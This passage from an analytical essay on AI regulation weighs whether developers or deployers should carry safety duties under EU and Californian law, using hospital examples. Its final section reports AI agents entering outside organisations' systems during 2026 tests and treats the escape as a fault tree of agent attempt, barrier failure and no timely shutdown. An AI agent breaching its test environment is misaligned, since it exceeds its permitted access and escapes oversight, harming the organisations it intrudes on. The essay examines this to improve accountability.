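The legal division of duties fits worst with diffusion of responsibility, where harm comes from many firms at once. Suppose ten companies sell AI purchasing agents to hospitals, and each has a tenth of the market. When stocks of an antibiotic look low, every agent orders 20% more than usual. One company's agents alone would raise national demand by 2%, which suppliers can cover if they keep 5% in reserve. Each company therefore tests its own product, finds no danger and complies with the law. But when all ten companies' agents react to the same news, demand rises by 20% and hospitals run out.

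In this example, no provider has hidden a flaw and no hospital has ignored its instructions. Each company could discover the problem only by asking what would happen if its competitors' agents behaved the same way. A law could require companies to ask that, and the EU's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover some harms that spread through society. But under the Code, each company is told to assess the risks "stemming from the model", so somebody else still has to look at the whole market. A regulator could run the ten agents together in a simulation, or require them to stagger their orders.

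SB 53 fits such harms even less well, because it counts only harm from a single incident to which one developer's model materially contributes. Critch and Russell's production web would probably not meet this definition until people began to die in large numbers.

### The case for putting duties on developers

Developers know how they trained a model, what data they used and which tests it failed, and they can change the model. If the triage company fixes its model, every hospital gets the fix. Otherwise, each of the 300 hospitals would need its own workaround. The most advanced models also have only a handful of developers for a regulator to supervise, but a vast number of deployers.

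Developers are also in a better position to collect enough evidence. Suppose the triage model is supposed to detect 80% of sepsis cases but detects only 70% among the elderly. In a hospital with records of 20 elderly patients with sepsis, the model would detect 14 of them on average, instead of 16. A model that really did detect 80% would detect 14 or fewer about 20% of the time by chance, so the hospital couldn't conclude much. If 300 hospitals of the same size pooled their records, they would have 6,000 patients and about 600 more missed cases than expected. Chance would rarely account for more than about 60. One hospital can't get this evidence from its own records, however diligent it is, and the developer is the obvious organisation to collect the pooled figures.

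There are two main objections. One is moral hazard, since most of the harm falls on other people, but this is an argument for enforcement and outside checks. The other is that a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods of anticipating misuse remain immature for the most advanced systems, partly because their capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software people combine them with. A developer that had to prevent every possible misuse might reasonably decide not to release anything.

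### The case for putting duties on deployers

Deployers know things about the setting that a developer's tests can't fully capture. A hospital knows how old its patients are, how crowded its emergency department gets, and whether nurses feel able to question a model's score. The same model could be safe in a quiet clinic where a doctor reviews every case, and dangerous in a department with two nurses and 60 people waiting.

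Deployers also control how a model is used. They can stop using it the same day, while a developer may need weeks to repair it and a regulator may need months to order its withdrawal. If deployers had no duties, they would have little reason to ask difficult questions before buying. A hospital responsible for its choice of model might demand test results for elderly patients, and that demand would give developers a commercial reason to produce them.

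Many deployers are small, which weakens this case. A rural hospital can't employ an AI safety team, and if the law expects it to act as though it did, it will probably fill in a form and carry on as before. Duties that need only local knowledge, such as making sure nurses can overrule the scores, are more realistic.

The sensible division therefore gives each duty to whoever has both the information and the power to carry it out. A new ban in the European Union's Omnibus does this well. It applies from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such material, not by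 producing an image accidentally.

The part of this rule that applies to providers depends on precautions, which TASRA's five questions do not cover. Regulators will still have to argue about what is "reasonable", but the argument will at least be about the company's conduct.

### AI agents under test

The EU and Californian rules both divide duties less clearly before a product has customers. In 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. These intrusions weren't societal-scale harms, but they are a useful test case for the division between developers and deployers. The companies that built the agents ran some of the tests, and outside evaluators ran others.

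The division of duties hardly matters when the same company develops and deploys an agent. That company knows what the agent can do, sets the limits of the test and can stop it, and there is no other organisation in the chain to blame if the agent gets out.

An outside evaluator complicates this division of duties. The developer knows the agent best, but the evaluator may have configured the test and may be the only one watching it. An intrusion happens only if the agent attempts it, the barriers around the test fail, and nobody can stop it in time. In a fault tree, these would be three branches under an AND gate. The developer might be responsible for the first and the evaluator for the other two. If each assumed that the other had checked the barriers, nobody would be taking responsibility for the second branch.

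The AI Act doesn't settle who should have checked. An evaluator looks like a deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority. But the deployer duties in Article 26 cover only high-risk systems, and testing hacking ability isn't obviously one of the listed uses. The Act may not apply at all to an unreleased model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers presumably had planned trials in mind, not a laboratory test that reached the real world by mistake.

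The Code covers more than this exclusion suggests, because its signatories agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. SB 53 also applies to some unreleased models, because it covers internal use. Both address large-scale harm, though, and an intrusion that kills nobody and costs a few million dollars is far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk. The organisation whose systems the agent entered would have to rely mainly on ordinary law, such as negligence and computer misuse law.

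A developer and an evaluator can fill much of this gap with a contract, agreed before the test starts, that states who checks that the agent can't reach outside systems, who watches it while it runs, who has the authority to shut it down, and who informs anyone it harms.
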